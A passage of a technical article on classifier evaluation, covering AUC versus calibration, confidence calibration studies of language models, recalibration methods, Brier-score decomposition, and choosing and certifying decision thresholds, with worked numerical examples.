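When outcomes are dependent, maximizing expected AUC can even put cases in the wrong order. Byrne's counterexample has four cases and three possible outcomes. Either cases 1 and 2 are both positive (probability 1/2), or only case 3 is (7/16), or only case 4 is (1/16). Cases 1 and 2 therefore each have a true probability of 1/2, while cases 3 and 4 have 7/16 and 1/16.

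| Positive cases | Probability | AUC with the true ordering (1 and 2 tied, then 3, then 4) | AUC with case 3 moved to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 only | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 only | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected AUC** | | 31/48 ≈ 0.646 | 33/48 ≈ 0.688 |

Moving case 3 to the top puts two pairs in the wrong order if cases 1 and 2 are positive, and corrects two pairs if case 3 is the only positive. The first outcome is slightly more likely. But two positives and two negatives form four pairs, while one positive and three negatives form only three, so each pair counts for more when case 3 is the positive one. The problem arises because AUC divides by the number of pairs. The Mann-Whitney U, which counts correct pairs without dividing, is always highest on average for the true ordering.

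Byrne calls this example contrived and gives another in which the dependence comes from uncertainty about which of two models is right. There are 100 cases, and 10 of them have some feature. Under model A, cases with the feature are positive with a probability of 0.4 and the others with 0.5. Under model B, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9. If the models are equally likely, the average probabilities are 0.675 with the feature and 0.7 without, so an honest forecaster ranks cases without the feature higher. This ordering has an expected AUC of 0.496, which is lower than the 0.504 of the reverse ordering. Model B produces few negative cases and therefore few positive-negative pairs, so each of its pairs has more influence on the AUC.

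Even with such a large difference between the models, the gap is only 0.008. The gap is unlikely to matter when someone tests a trained classifier on thousands of unrelated cases. It is more relevant to forecasters who predict linked events, such as loan defaults that all depend on whether there is a recession. Byrne shows that the problem disappears if the number of positives is known in advance. In one Kaggle contest, the organisers told competitors that exactly half of the 8,960 outcomes were positive. Prati and Johari add that the true ordering is always best when there are only two or three cases, so the example with four is the smallest possible.

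Scoring cases one at a time causes a much worse problem. A forecaster who learns each outcome before scoring the next case can reach an AUC of 1 without any predictive skill, by scoring every new case above all past negatives and below all past positives. Whatever its outcome, the new case is then ranked correctly against the earlier ones. A researcher who evaluates forecasts made over time should therefore check whether the scores could have drifted in response to earlier outcomes before accepting a high AUC.

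### How well language models rank and state their confidence

Many recent studies measure both properties in language models. They ask a model how confident it is in an answer and treat correct answers as the positive cases.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of resolving them, give a probability for each, and then try to solve them. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved 9, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. In a reliability diagram of the results by probability band, every point is far below the diagonal.

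| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Always predicting the actual success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.093. Yet the AUC was 0.714, and the 17 problems given a probability of at least 0.75 were solved 3.3 times as often as the rest, so they would have been a good place to start with limited computing time.

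The model selected the problems to which it gave the highest probabilities of success. Selecting this way tends to favor overestimates, so its probabilities for conjectures in general may be less inflated. The AUC is based on only nine successes. Its standard error is about 0.10 by the Hanley-McNeil formula, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.91.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that corrected confidence ratings can be well calibrated but still rank answers poorly. Four older models, including GPT-4o, answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence on a ten-step scale. The ECE of these ratings was between 0.159 and 0.266, and mapping the ratings to observed accuracy on separate questions cut it to between 0.001 and 0.032. The AUC was only 0.533 to 0.604. Kumaran and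 colleagues treat it as unchanged by the correction, which is exact if the mapping merges no two ratings. GPT-4o's corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.001 but an AUC of 0.546, so it was close to a constant forecast of the model's average accuracy. Confidence taken from the models' answer probabilities ranked the answers better, with AUCs from 0.631 to 0.746.

A reliability diagram can fail to show this difference. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared a small model's stated confidence with a measure taken from inside the model. On clean images the two reliability diagrams looked the same, but the AUC for telling correct answers from mistakes was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal measure. The model was nearly always right and nearly always stated that it was confident, which is enough for a low ECE.

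*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that three confidence measures would differ in calibration, but their expected calibration errors were nearly identical, at 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for an internal measure and 0.043 for a measure based on consensus in the model's behaviour. These figures come from partly different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little. The consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it sorted answers into groups whose accuracy differed much more.

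Models that rank well are sometimes also well calibrated. Dai and Wang tested six models on three sets of questions, and the models with higher AUCs almost always had lower ECEs. GPT-5.2 was best on both, with an AUC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.08, and Qwen3-30B was worst on both, with 0.74 and 0.17. The three most common confidence values made up at least 78% of each model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those, so its log loss would be infinite because it gave some wrong answers with complete certainty.

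The Brier score depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence tracks whether it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure of calibration for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which can be answered only by someone who has been in a particular place. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103, while a human volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. If each had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence, the model would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore improved much more on a constant forecast than the model's did, although their Brier scores were nearly equal.

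A method can improve the Brier score without improving AUC. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimate, while a model is still reasoning, whether its final answer will be correct. The version of their method that uses a single numerical signal had a better Brier score than a moving average in all nine settings they tested, but it beat the strongest of several simple baselines on AUC in only one. Its largest gain in the Brier score, 0.182, came on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where its AUC was 0.107 lower than the strongest baseline's. The comparison is a little uneven because the two metrics use different baselines.

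Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more for stated confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, since a model could inflate all its confidences equally and keep the same AUC. The study of small vision-language models recommends AUC over ECE, because ECE did not reflect the large difference between its two signals. The right choice depends on how the confidence is used. A team that sends the least confident 5% of answers to a human reviewer needs only a good ranking, while a system that answers by itself whenever its confidence exceeds 90% also needs the confidence values to be accurate.

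## Turning a ranking into calibrated probabilities

AUC ignores whether scores are accurate probabilities. Recalibration uses labelled cases to fit a function that turns each score into an estimate of the probability that a case with that score is positive. This doesn't change the classifier, so it also works when the classifier's inner workings are unknown. Most common methods preserve the ranking, except that some create ties.

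### Why the fit needs its own data

A classifier usually separates its training cases better than new ones. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a calibration function fitted to the training cases therefore gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Suppose every positive training case scores above 0.9 and every negative one below 0.1. The function would then give any score above 0.9 a probability near 1, even if only 70% of new cases with such scores are positive.

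The simplest solution is to set aside some labelled cases, called a calibration set, before training, but this leaves fewer cases for training the classifier. Cross-validation avoids this loss. scikit-learn's default procedure splits the data into k parts, trains a classifier on all but one part, fits the recalibration function to its scores on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. A new case gets the average of the k resulting probabilities, and this averaging can change the ranking. Another option, which takes less computation at prediction time, is to fit one function to all the cross-validated scores and apply it to one classifier trained on all the data.

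The recalibrated probabilities should then face a test on yet other cases, because the fit has already used the labels in the calibration set.

### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities. It passes the score s through an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b × s)))

Fitting a and b to minimize log loss on the calibration set is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. For the eight cases, a is −3.12 and b is 6.24. If b is positive, the function is strictly increasing, so the AUC stays the same.

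The scores in the running example already look like probabilities, so we can fit the curve to their log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), instead of the raw scores. This fit gives a = 0 and b = 1.38.

| Case | Score | Platt scaling of the score | Platt scaling of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| positive | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| negative | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| positive | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
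| positive | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| negative | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| negative | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| negative | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **AUC** | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| **Log loss** | 0.456 | 0.460 | 0.443 |
| **Brier score** | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.152 |

Platt scaling fitted directly to the scores makes the log loss slightly worse, even on the cases used for the fit. No choice of a and b gives back the original scores, so the best S-shaped curve can be worse than no change. When the scaling is fitted to the log-odds of the scores instead, a = 0 and b = 1 give back the original scores, so the fit can't raise the log loss on these cases. The Brier score still rises slightly because the fit doesn't minimise it.

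Platt scaling works on raw scores of any scale. Dividing all eight scores by ten, for example, would multiply b by ten and leave the probabilities unchanged.

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs few labelled cases. According to the scikit-learn documentation, it is most effective for small samples. It works best if the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance, which is often untrue when one class is rare. It also suits underconfident classifiers such as random forests, which average many decision trees and so rarely give a probability near 0 or 1.

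### Temperature scaling with two classes

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, which is the same as Platt scaling of the log-odds with the intercept a fixed at 0. In the running example, Platt scaling also gives a = 0, so the two methods agree, with T = 1/1.38 = 0.72. A temperature below 1 moves probabilities away from 0.5, and one above 1 moves them towards it.

Temperature scaling is hard to overfit because it estimates only one number. But it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move any other probability across 0.5, so it is nearly useless when all the probabilities are too low. For the eight scores divided by ten, the best temperature is about 10.8, which puts all eight probabilities between 0.39 and 0.45. The log loss is then 0.682, hardly better than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5.

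Adding the intercept a solves this problem. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compared scaling with and without the intercept on 104 two-class data sets and found that the intercept gave a noticeable improvement. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling failed on a data set for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company. The classifiers were sets of decision trees trained with extra weight on one class, and their probabilities were concentrated in two clusters. Extra weight on the rarer class makes it look more common than it is, which shifts the log-odds in a way that temperature scaling cannot undo.

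### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It gives each case in the calibration set a value so that the values never fall as the scores rise, and it picks the values with the smallest squared distance from the labels, coded 0 and 1. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV), which dates from 1955, finds them:

1. Sort the cases from the lowest score to the highest and start with the labels as values. For the eight cases these are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.
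2. Look for a value that is lower than the one before it. The value falls from 1 at the score 0.6 to 0 at the score 0.7, so both cases get their average, 1/2.
3. Check again. The case at 0.4 still has a value of 1, above the 1/2 that follows it, so all three cases get their average, 2/3.
4. Stop when no value is lower than the one before it. The values are now 0, 0, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1.

Scores from 0.1 to 0.3 become 0, scores from 0.4 to 0.7 become 2/3, and scores of 0.8 and 0.9 become 1. The algorithm uses the scores only for sorting, so squaring them or dividing them by ten gives the same eight values.

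Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the calibration set, because it gives each group of tied cases a probability equal to the group's share of positives. This doesn't carry over to new cases, and the fit can be far too confident for the highest and lowest scores. If a new negative case scored 0.85, it would get a probability of 1, and the log loss would be infinite. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, point out that this overconfidence can occur even if the classifier ranks new cases well. If the highest score in the calibration set belongs to a positive case, every new case with a higher score gets a probability of 1.

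Berta and colleagues avoid this in the 2023 preprint of their paper with Laplace smoothing, which adds imaginary cases to each group. Adding one positive and one negative case per group changes the three probabilities in the running example to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.75.

Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, first adding the case as a negative and then as a positive. For a new case with a score of 0.85, the first run gives p0 = 0.6 and the second gives p1 = 1. The final probability is p1/(1 − p0 + p1), here 1/1.4 = 0.71. The gap between p0 and p1 also shows how imprecise an estimate from eight cases is at a score of 0.85.

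Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the scores, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it does as well as Platt scaling or better once there are about 1,000 cases.

### The convex hull of the ROC curve

Isotonic regression puts the eight cases into the same three groups as the grades in the earlier rounding example, so it also raises the AUC from 0.875 to 0.9375. The negative case at 0.7 now ties with the positive cases at 0.6 and 0.4 instead of outscoring them.

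The new AUC is the area under the convex hull of the old ROC curve. The hull follows the path of a string stretched over the curve from the bottom left corner to the top right. The string goes up the left edge to a TPR of 0.5, then straight to the point with an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 1, then along the top edge. It skips the dent caused by the negative case at 0.7. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that recalibration with PAV is equivalent to taking this hull, and Berta, Bach and Jordan formally proved that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the hull.

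Each straight piece of the hull corresponds to one group of tied cases, and its slope gives the group's probability. The probability is 1 for the vertical piece, which contains only positive cases, and 0 for the flat piece, which contains only negative ones. The sloping piece rises by 2/4 and moves right by 1/4, so it has two positive cases for each negative one and a probability of 2/3.

A classifier can reach points on the sloping piece by flagging tied cases at random. For example, always flagging the top two cases and flagging each of the three tied cases with probability 1/2 gives an expected FPR of 0.125 and an expected TPR of 0.75. Without randomization, the original scores give a TPR of at most 0.5 at an FPR of up to 0.125.

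The gain in AUC is in-sample because it is measured on the same labels that produced the ties. PAV uses these labels to merge cases where the classifier ranked them wrongly, and it can't do this for new cases, whose labels are unknown. On the calibration set, the AUC after isotonic regression can never be below 0.5, because in the worst case all the cases tie. Useless scores can therefore look useful. Averaged over all 70 sequences of four positive and four negative labels, the AUC is 0.5 before isotonic regression and 0.70 after it. On new cases, the ties usually lower the AUC a little, but breaking them by the original score restores the original ranking.

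### Splitting the Brier score into two parts

Since isotonic regression gives the same values for any version of the scores with the same order, it can separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the numbers. After isotonic regression, only the three cases with a probability of 2/3 contribute to the Brier score:

(1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9)/8 = 0.083

This number depends only on the labels and the ordering. Whatever the original Brier score has on top of it is miscalibration.

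| | As given | Squared | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.191 | 0.436 |
| Brier score after isotonic regression | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Miscalibration (the difference, before rounding) | 0.067 | 0.108 | 0.352 |

The remaining 0.083 means more next to a baseline. Always predicting the prevalence has a Brier score of 0.25 here, so the ranking is worth 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167. Together,

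Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

which for the original scores is 0.067 − 0.167 + 0.25 = 0.150. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the constant forecast and depends only on the prevalence.

Allan Murphy published a decomposition of this form in a meteorology journal in 1973. It groups cases with the same forecast probability and compares that probability with the group's share of positives. This works for weather forecasts in steps of 10%, but most classifiers give nearly every case its own score. In the running example, each case would be its own group with a share of 0 or 1, so the whole 0.150 would count as miscalibration and discrimination would be perfect. Binning the scores doesn't solve the problem. With two bins split at 0.5, miscalibration is 0, discrimination is 0.0625 and uncertainty is 0.25, which gives 0 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.1875 instead of 0.150, because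 the scores within a bin differ.

In 2021, Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan measured the two parts by the Brier score after isotonic regression, as in the table above. PAV forms the groups, so there is no need to choose bins. The method has the same in-sample bias as the AUC. On the calibration set, isotonic regression always matches or beats the original scores, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier will appear somewhat miscalibrated, especially in a small sample.

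Log loss can be split in the same way. Isotonic regression lowers the log loss of all three versions to 0.239, which leaves 0.217, 0.303 and 1.149 as miscalibration (computed before rounding). *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) proves that, among all assignments that keep the order of the scores, PAV's is best for every rule in a broad family of proper scoring rules. The family includes log loss, the Brier score and the cost of errors at any single threshold, so there is no need to choose one before calibrating.

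### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, a classifier that was calibrated before needs no new fit. Adding the same number to the log-odds of every case corrects the probabilities:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the old prevalence and q is the new one. In other words, the odds of each case change by the same factor as the odds of the whole population.

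Suppose again that the test set contains ten copies of each negative case, so the prevalence falls from 1/2 to 1/11. The population's odds of being positive fall from 1 to 1/10, so the odds for every case fall by a factor of ten. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which fall to 0.9, so the score becomes 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.0625.

| On the 44 cases | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores | Always predicting 1/11 |
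|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Log loss | 0.469 | 0.220 | 0.305 |

With the correction, the classifier beats the constant forecast on both log loss and the Brier score.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of positive and negative cases have changed, and that the cases within each class look the same as before. This is called label shift. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies the problem for banks, which have to adjust their estimates of current borrowers' probability of default before anyone knows who will default, often with only an estimate of the overall default rate. Tasche shows that many different adjustments can match this rate, so the bank has to assume something about what has changed. Label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so label shift alone cannot explain a different AUC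 on the new cases.

Multiplying every probability by the same factor can produce values above 1. If the average has to rise from 0.5 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5 turns 0.9 into 1.35. Capping the results at 1 creates ties at the top. The log-odds shift turns 0.9 into 0.96 instead.

Brümmer and du Preez keep prevalence out of the recalibration by adapting PAV to produce likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a score is among positive cases than among negative ones. For the group of three tied cases it is 2, the slope of the hull. Multiplying it by the odds in the population gives the odds for the case. At a prevalence of 1/2 these are 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, and at a prevalence of 1/11 they are 0.2 to 1, a probability of 1/6. Running PAV directly on the 44 cases gives the same answer, since the tied group then has two positives and ten negatives. The method is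 meant for forensic speaker recognition, where an expert can report how strongly a recording supports the suspect being the speaker without estimating how likely that was before the recording is considered.

### What recalibration cannot improve

Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function keeps their order, so it never improves the ranking. A nondecreasing function that maps different scores to the same probability can turn a misordered pair into a tie, but it can't put the pair in the correct order.

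A function that reverses part of the order could in principle do better, for example if cases with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 were positive less often than those between 0.5 and 0.6. But such reversals are usually due to noise in the calibration set. In *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, a small tree-based model recalibrated scores better when it had to keep their order.

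Recalibration also cannot add information. The same paper explains that no function of the scores can lower refinement error, the part of the loss that remains after perfect recalibration. A function that gives different scores different probabilities leaves this error unchanged, and one that merges scores can increase it. At the extreme, a function that gives every case the prevalence in the calibration set is well calibrated but removes all discrimination.

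Recalibration relies on new cases resembling those in the calibration set. The prevalence correction handles a difference in prevalence, but other differences require new labels.

### Which methods help in practice

Two large comparisons from 2026 tested the methods on many data sets, and both found that recalibration often makes good classifiers slightly worse.

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five calibration methods to 21 classifiers on two-class tabular data. Venn-Abers prediction lowered average log loss by 14.2%. Beta calibration lowered it by 13.7% and helped most often, in 67% of cases. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) introduced this method in *Beta calibration*. It adds a third parameter to Platt scaling of the log-odds, so it can correct high and low scores by different amounts. Platt scaling lowered average log loss by 9.8% but helped in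 only half of the cases. Isotonic regression slightly raised average log loss, although it lowered the average Brier score by 3.7%. This fits its overconfidence at both ends of the range, since log loss penalizes a confident error much more than the Brier score does.

The effect of recalibration varied widely between classifiers, which the averages don't show. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple older method, but it worsened the log loss of CatBoost, a strong tree-based model. TabICL, the best of the 21 classifiers, also ranked ahead of its recalibrated versions.

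All five methods lowered the AUC more often than they raised it. On average, beta calibration raised it by 0.062%, and the other four lowered it by less than a percentage point. Platt scaling applies a strictly increasing function, which cannot change the AUC, so something else must explain its losses. One possible cause is that Manokhin and Grønhaug trained the recalibrated classifiers on fewer cases, because some had to go into the calibration set. They point out that their results therefore mix the effect of the recalibration function with the effect of a smaller training set. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone with little data, who would also have to take the calibration cases out of the training set.

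CalArena avoids this problem by applying every method to the stored predictions of the same trained models. It covers nearly 2,000 combinations of a model and a data set, including 1,159 with two classes. Berta and colleagues rank the methods by win rate, the average share of the other methods that a method beats on the Brier score. They count leaving the probabilities unchanged as one of the methods.

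| Two-class predictions | Combinations | Win rate with no recalibration | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models on tabular data | 832 | about 0.5 | about 0.6 (spline, quadratic, beta) |
| Recent models on tabular data | 314 | below 0.5 | above 0.7 (spline, quadratic, beta) |
| Neural networks on images | 13 | below 0.2 | above 0.8 (Platt scaling of the log-odds) |

On the older tabular models, no method was consistently better than leaving the scores unchanged. On images, recalibration nearly always helped, though this result rests on only 13 combinations from three data sets. Averaged over the three groups, the best methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling of the log-odds and beta calibration, all of which apply a smooth curve to the log-odds or something close to them. Spline calibration, which fits a flexible smooth curve, came fourth.

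Applying Platt scaling to probabilities rather than log-odds, as scikit-learn does, made the older tabular models worse. This choice may be one reason studies disagree about Platt scaling. The eight cases showed the same effect on a small scale.

Methods that create ties did poorly in CalArena. Isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins its steps with sloping lines. Yet methods based on bins did well on ECE, which ignores any loss of discrimination, so a researcher who compared methods on ECE alone would choose ones that make the Brier score worse.

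In a smaller study of the telephone company's customers, *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* instead found isotonic regression best for four of the five classifiers. Platt scaling halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated classifiers but made a well-calibrated one slightly worse. The study used only one data set, and its probabilities were badly distorted, which gives a flexible method more to correct.

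More labelled cases allow more flexible methods. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, temperature scaling with and without an intercept and quadratic scaling performed about equally well on small calibration sets, and quadratic scaling did better on larger ones. With any method, comparing the log loss or Brier score before and after recalibration on separate test cases shows whether the original probabilities were better and should be kept.

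### Training for discrimination first

If recalibration can correct the probabilities afterwards, training can focus on the ranking. In 2012, Menon and colleagues proposed training a model to rank positive cases above negative ones and then applying isotonic regression to its scores. They prove that a model outputs the true probabilities if it has the best possible AUC and its scores are calibrated. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so a better ranking gives better probabilities.

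*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to deciding when to stop training. Neural networks usually pass over their training data many times, and researchers keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which reach their lowest points at different times, so the version with the lowest total loss does not minimize either one. Once a network separates the classes in its training data, further training makes it more and more confident, and its calibration on new cases gets worse even while it may still be learning to tell the classes apart.

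Berta and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling to the validation predictions after each training pass and keep the version of the network with the lowest loss after scaling. They tested this on three data sets with two kinds of image-recognition network, training each network ten times for 300 passes. Temperature scaling at the end of training gave a lower log loss on test data than no recalibration. Choosing the version by its loss after scaling lowered it further, and did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy.

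They also tested the approach on 196 tabular data sets with three kinds of model. It lowered the log loss on most data sets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results were less clear on small or easy ones. It also often gave a better AUC than the usual stopping rule. Temperature scaling does not change the AUC of a two-class model, so this gain came from keeping a different version of the model.

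## Setting a threshold and checking that it holds on new data

Someone still has to pick a threshold before good scores can lead to decisions. AUC doesn't help with this because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. The choice has to rest on information outside the ranking, such as how much harm each kind of error does, how many flagged cases people can handle, or how many false alarms they will accept.

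### A threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a case is positive with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p ≥ F/(F + M)

so the right-hand side is the threshold, c. The usual reference for this rule is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, c is 1/5 = 0.2. The rule also works backwards. Performing advanced surgery when the ADNEX model puts the probability of malignancy at 10% or more implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating too extensively on a benign tumour.

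With c = 0.2, the classifier in the running example flags every case except the negative one at 0.1. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4, its three false alarms cost 3. Dividing the scores by ten leaves the AUC at 0.875 but lowers the highest score to 0.09, so a threshold of 0.2 flags nothing and the four misses cost 16. Flagging all eight cases would cost 4. Platt scaling solves the problem because it gives the same probabilities for both versions of the scores. With those probabilities, a threshold of 0.2 flags six cases at a cost of 2.

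According to scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, the formula is enough if the model is calibrated and the data set is large and representative. In its credit example, approving a bad customer costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. The page gives the threshold as 1/5, but that is the cost ratio, which equals the odds at the threshold. The probability threshold is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6.

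If the predicted probabilities can't be trusted, an alternative is to try every threshold on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total loss. For the eight cases this is 0.4, which gives one false alarm, no misses and a total loss of 1. The method works for scores on any scale, but a threshold chosen from so few cases depends heavily on those particular cases. Here it is 0.4 only because the lowest-scoring positive case scored 0.4, and a new positive case at 0.35 would be missed.

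A tuned threshold also depends on the prevalence in the tuning data. If the test set contains ten copies of each negative case, a threshold of 0.4 produces ten false alarms, and the lowest-cost threshold becomes 0.8, with two misses and a cost of 8. The cost formula handles this change without tuning if the probabilities are corrected for the new prevalence. The correction from the previous section turns 0.9 into 0.47, 0.8 into 0.29 and 0.7 into 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 on the corrected probabilities flags the same two cases as the tuned threshold of 0.8.

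### A threshold from capacity or from an FPR limit

If reviewers have time for three of every eight cases, they can use the ranking alone and take the three with the highest scores, which are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the running example. When cases arrive one at a time, there is no list to sort, so the team needs a threshold. It can use the lowest score selected in a recent batch, which is 0.7 here. The workload then stays the same only as long as the distribution of scores does. Even if the number of flags is fixed, the number of errors can vary. For example, every flag is a false alarm in a week without any positive cases.

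Under an FPR limit, the threshold depends only on the scores of the negative cases. In the running example, a limit of 25% allows one false positive, so the classifier can flag every case that scores above 0.3, the second-highest negative score. A limit of 5% allows none, so the classifier can flag only cases that score above 0.7, the highest negative score.

The Neyman-Pearson criterion maximises the detection rate while keeping the false alarm rate below a limit. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* notes that the criterion treats the prior probabilities as unknown, so it suits problems where the prevalence is unknown. The earlier comparison of classifiers by TPR at a fixed FPR used the test cases themselves to set the threshold, but a threshold for actual use has to be fixed before the new cases arrive.

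| Method | Threshold | Cases flagged | TPR | FPR | Threshold if the scores are divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs (a miss costs four times a false alarm) | 0.2 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2, which flags none |
| Capacity for three cases | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07, which flags the same three |
| FPR limit of 25% | above 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | above 0.03, which flags the same five |

### How many of the flags are right

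Precision falls as positives get rarer, so most flags can be false alarms even when the FPR is low. With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.05 and a prevalence of 1%, a classifier that scores 10,000 cases raises 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

The next table keeps the TPR at 0.9 and gives the share of flags that are right for other combinations.

| Prevalence | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
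|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

For about half of the flags to be right, the FPR has to be roughly as low as the prevalence. A real classifier's TPR would also drop as its FPR was lowered, so the right-hand columns are optimistic. An FPR limit of 5% is common in research papers, but a team looking for something that happens once in a thousand cases would need a much stricter one.

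### How many negatives it takes to certify an FPR limit

An FPR measured on a few negative cases can be far from the true one. Flagging only scores above 0.7 produces no false positives in the running example, but with four negatives, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true FPR is below 53%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest number of negatives that can certify a limit. Suppose we set the threshold at the highest score among m independent negative cases and flag only new cases that score above it. The true FPR exceeds 5% only if all m scores happened to fall among the lowest 95% of negative scores. Each does so with probability 0.95, so together they do with probability 0.95^m. This is 0.051 for 58 cases and 0.049 for 59, so 59 negatives are the minimum for 95% confidence. The general formula is

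m ≥ log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − FPR limit)

| FPR limit | Independent negatives needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum of 59 negatives, the threshold is very strict. On average, only 1 in 60 new negatives will score above the highest of the 59, an FPR of 1.7%, so the classifier misses some positives that a lower threshold would catch. With more negatives, the threshold can be lower. The second-highest score is enough to certify a 5% limit with 100 negatives, and the twelfth-highest is enough with 372. If the threshold is the fifth-highest of 100, the true FPR will be above 5% in 44% of such calibrations, even though only 5% of the calibration negatives score at or above it.

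The guarantee requires independent cases. Fifty-nine prompts made from one template may provide little more evidence than a single prompt. The guarantee also holds only for new negatives from the same source as the old ones, and it does not cover how many positives the classifier will catch.

### False alarms over repeated checks

A monitor may check a long task many times, and a single false alarm is enough to interrupt it. If each check has a 5% FPR and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − 0.95^n.

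| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

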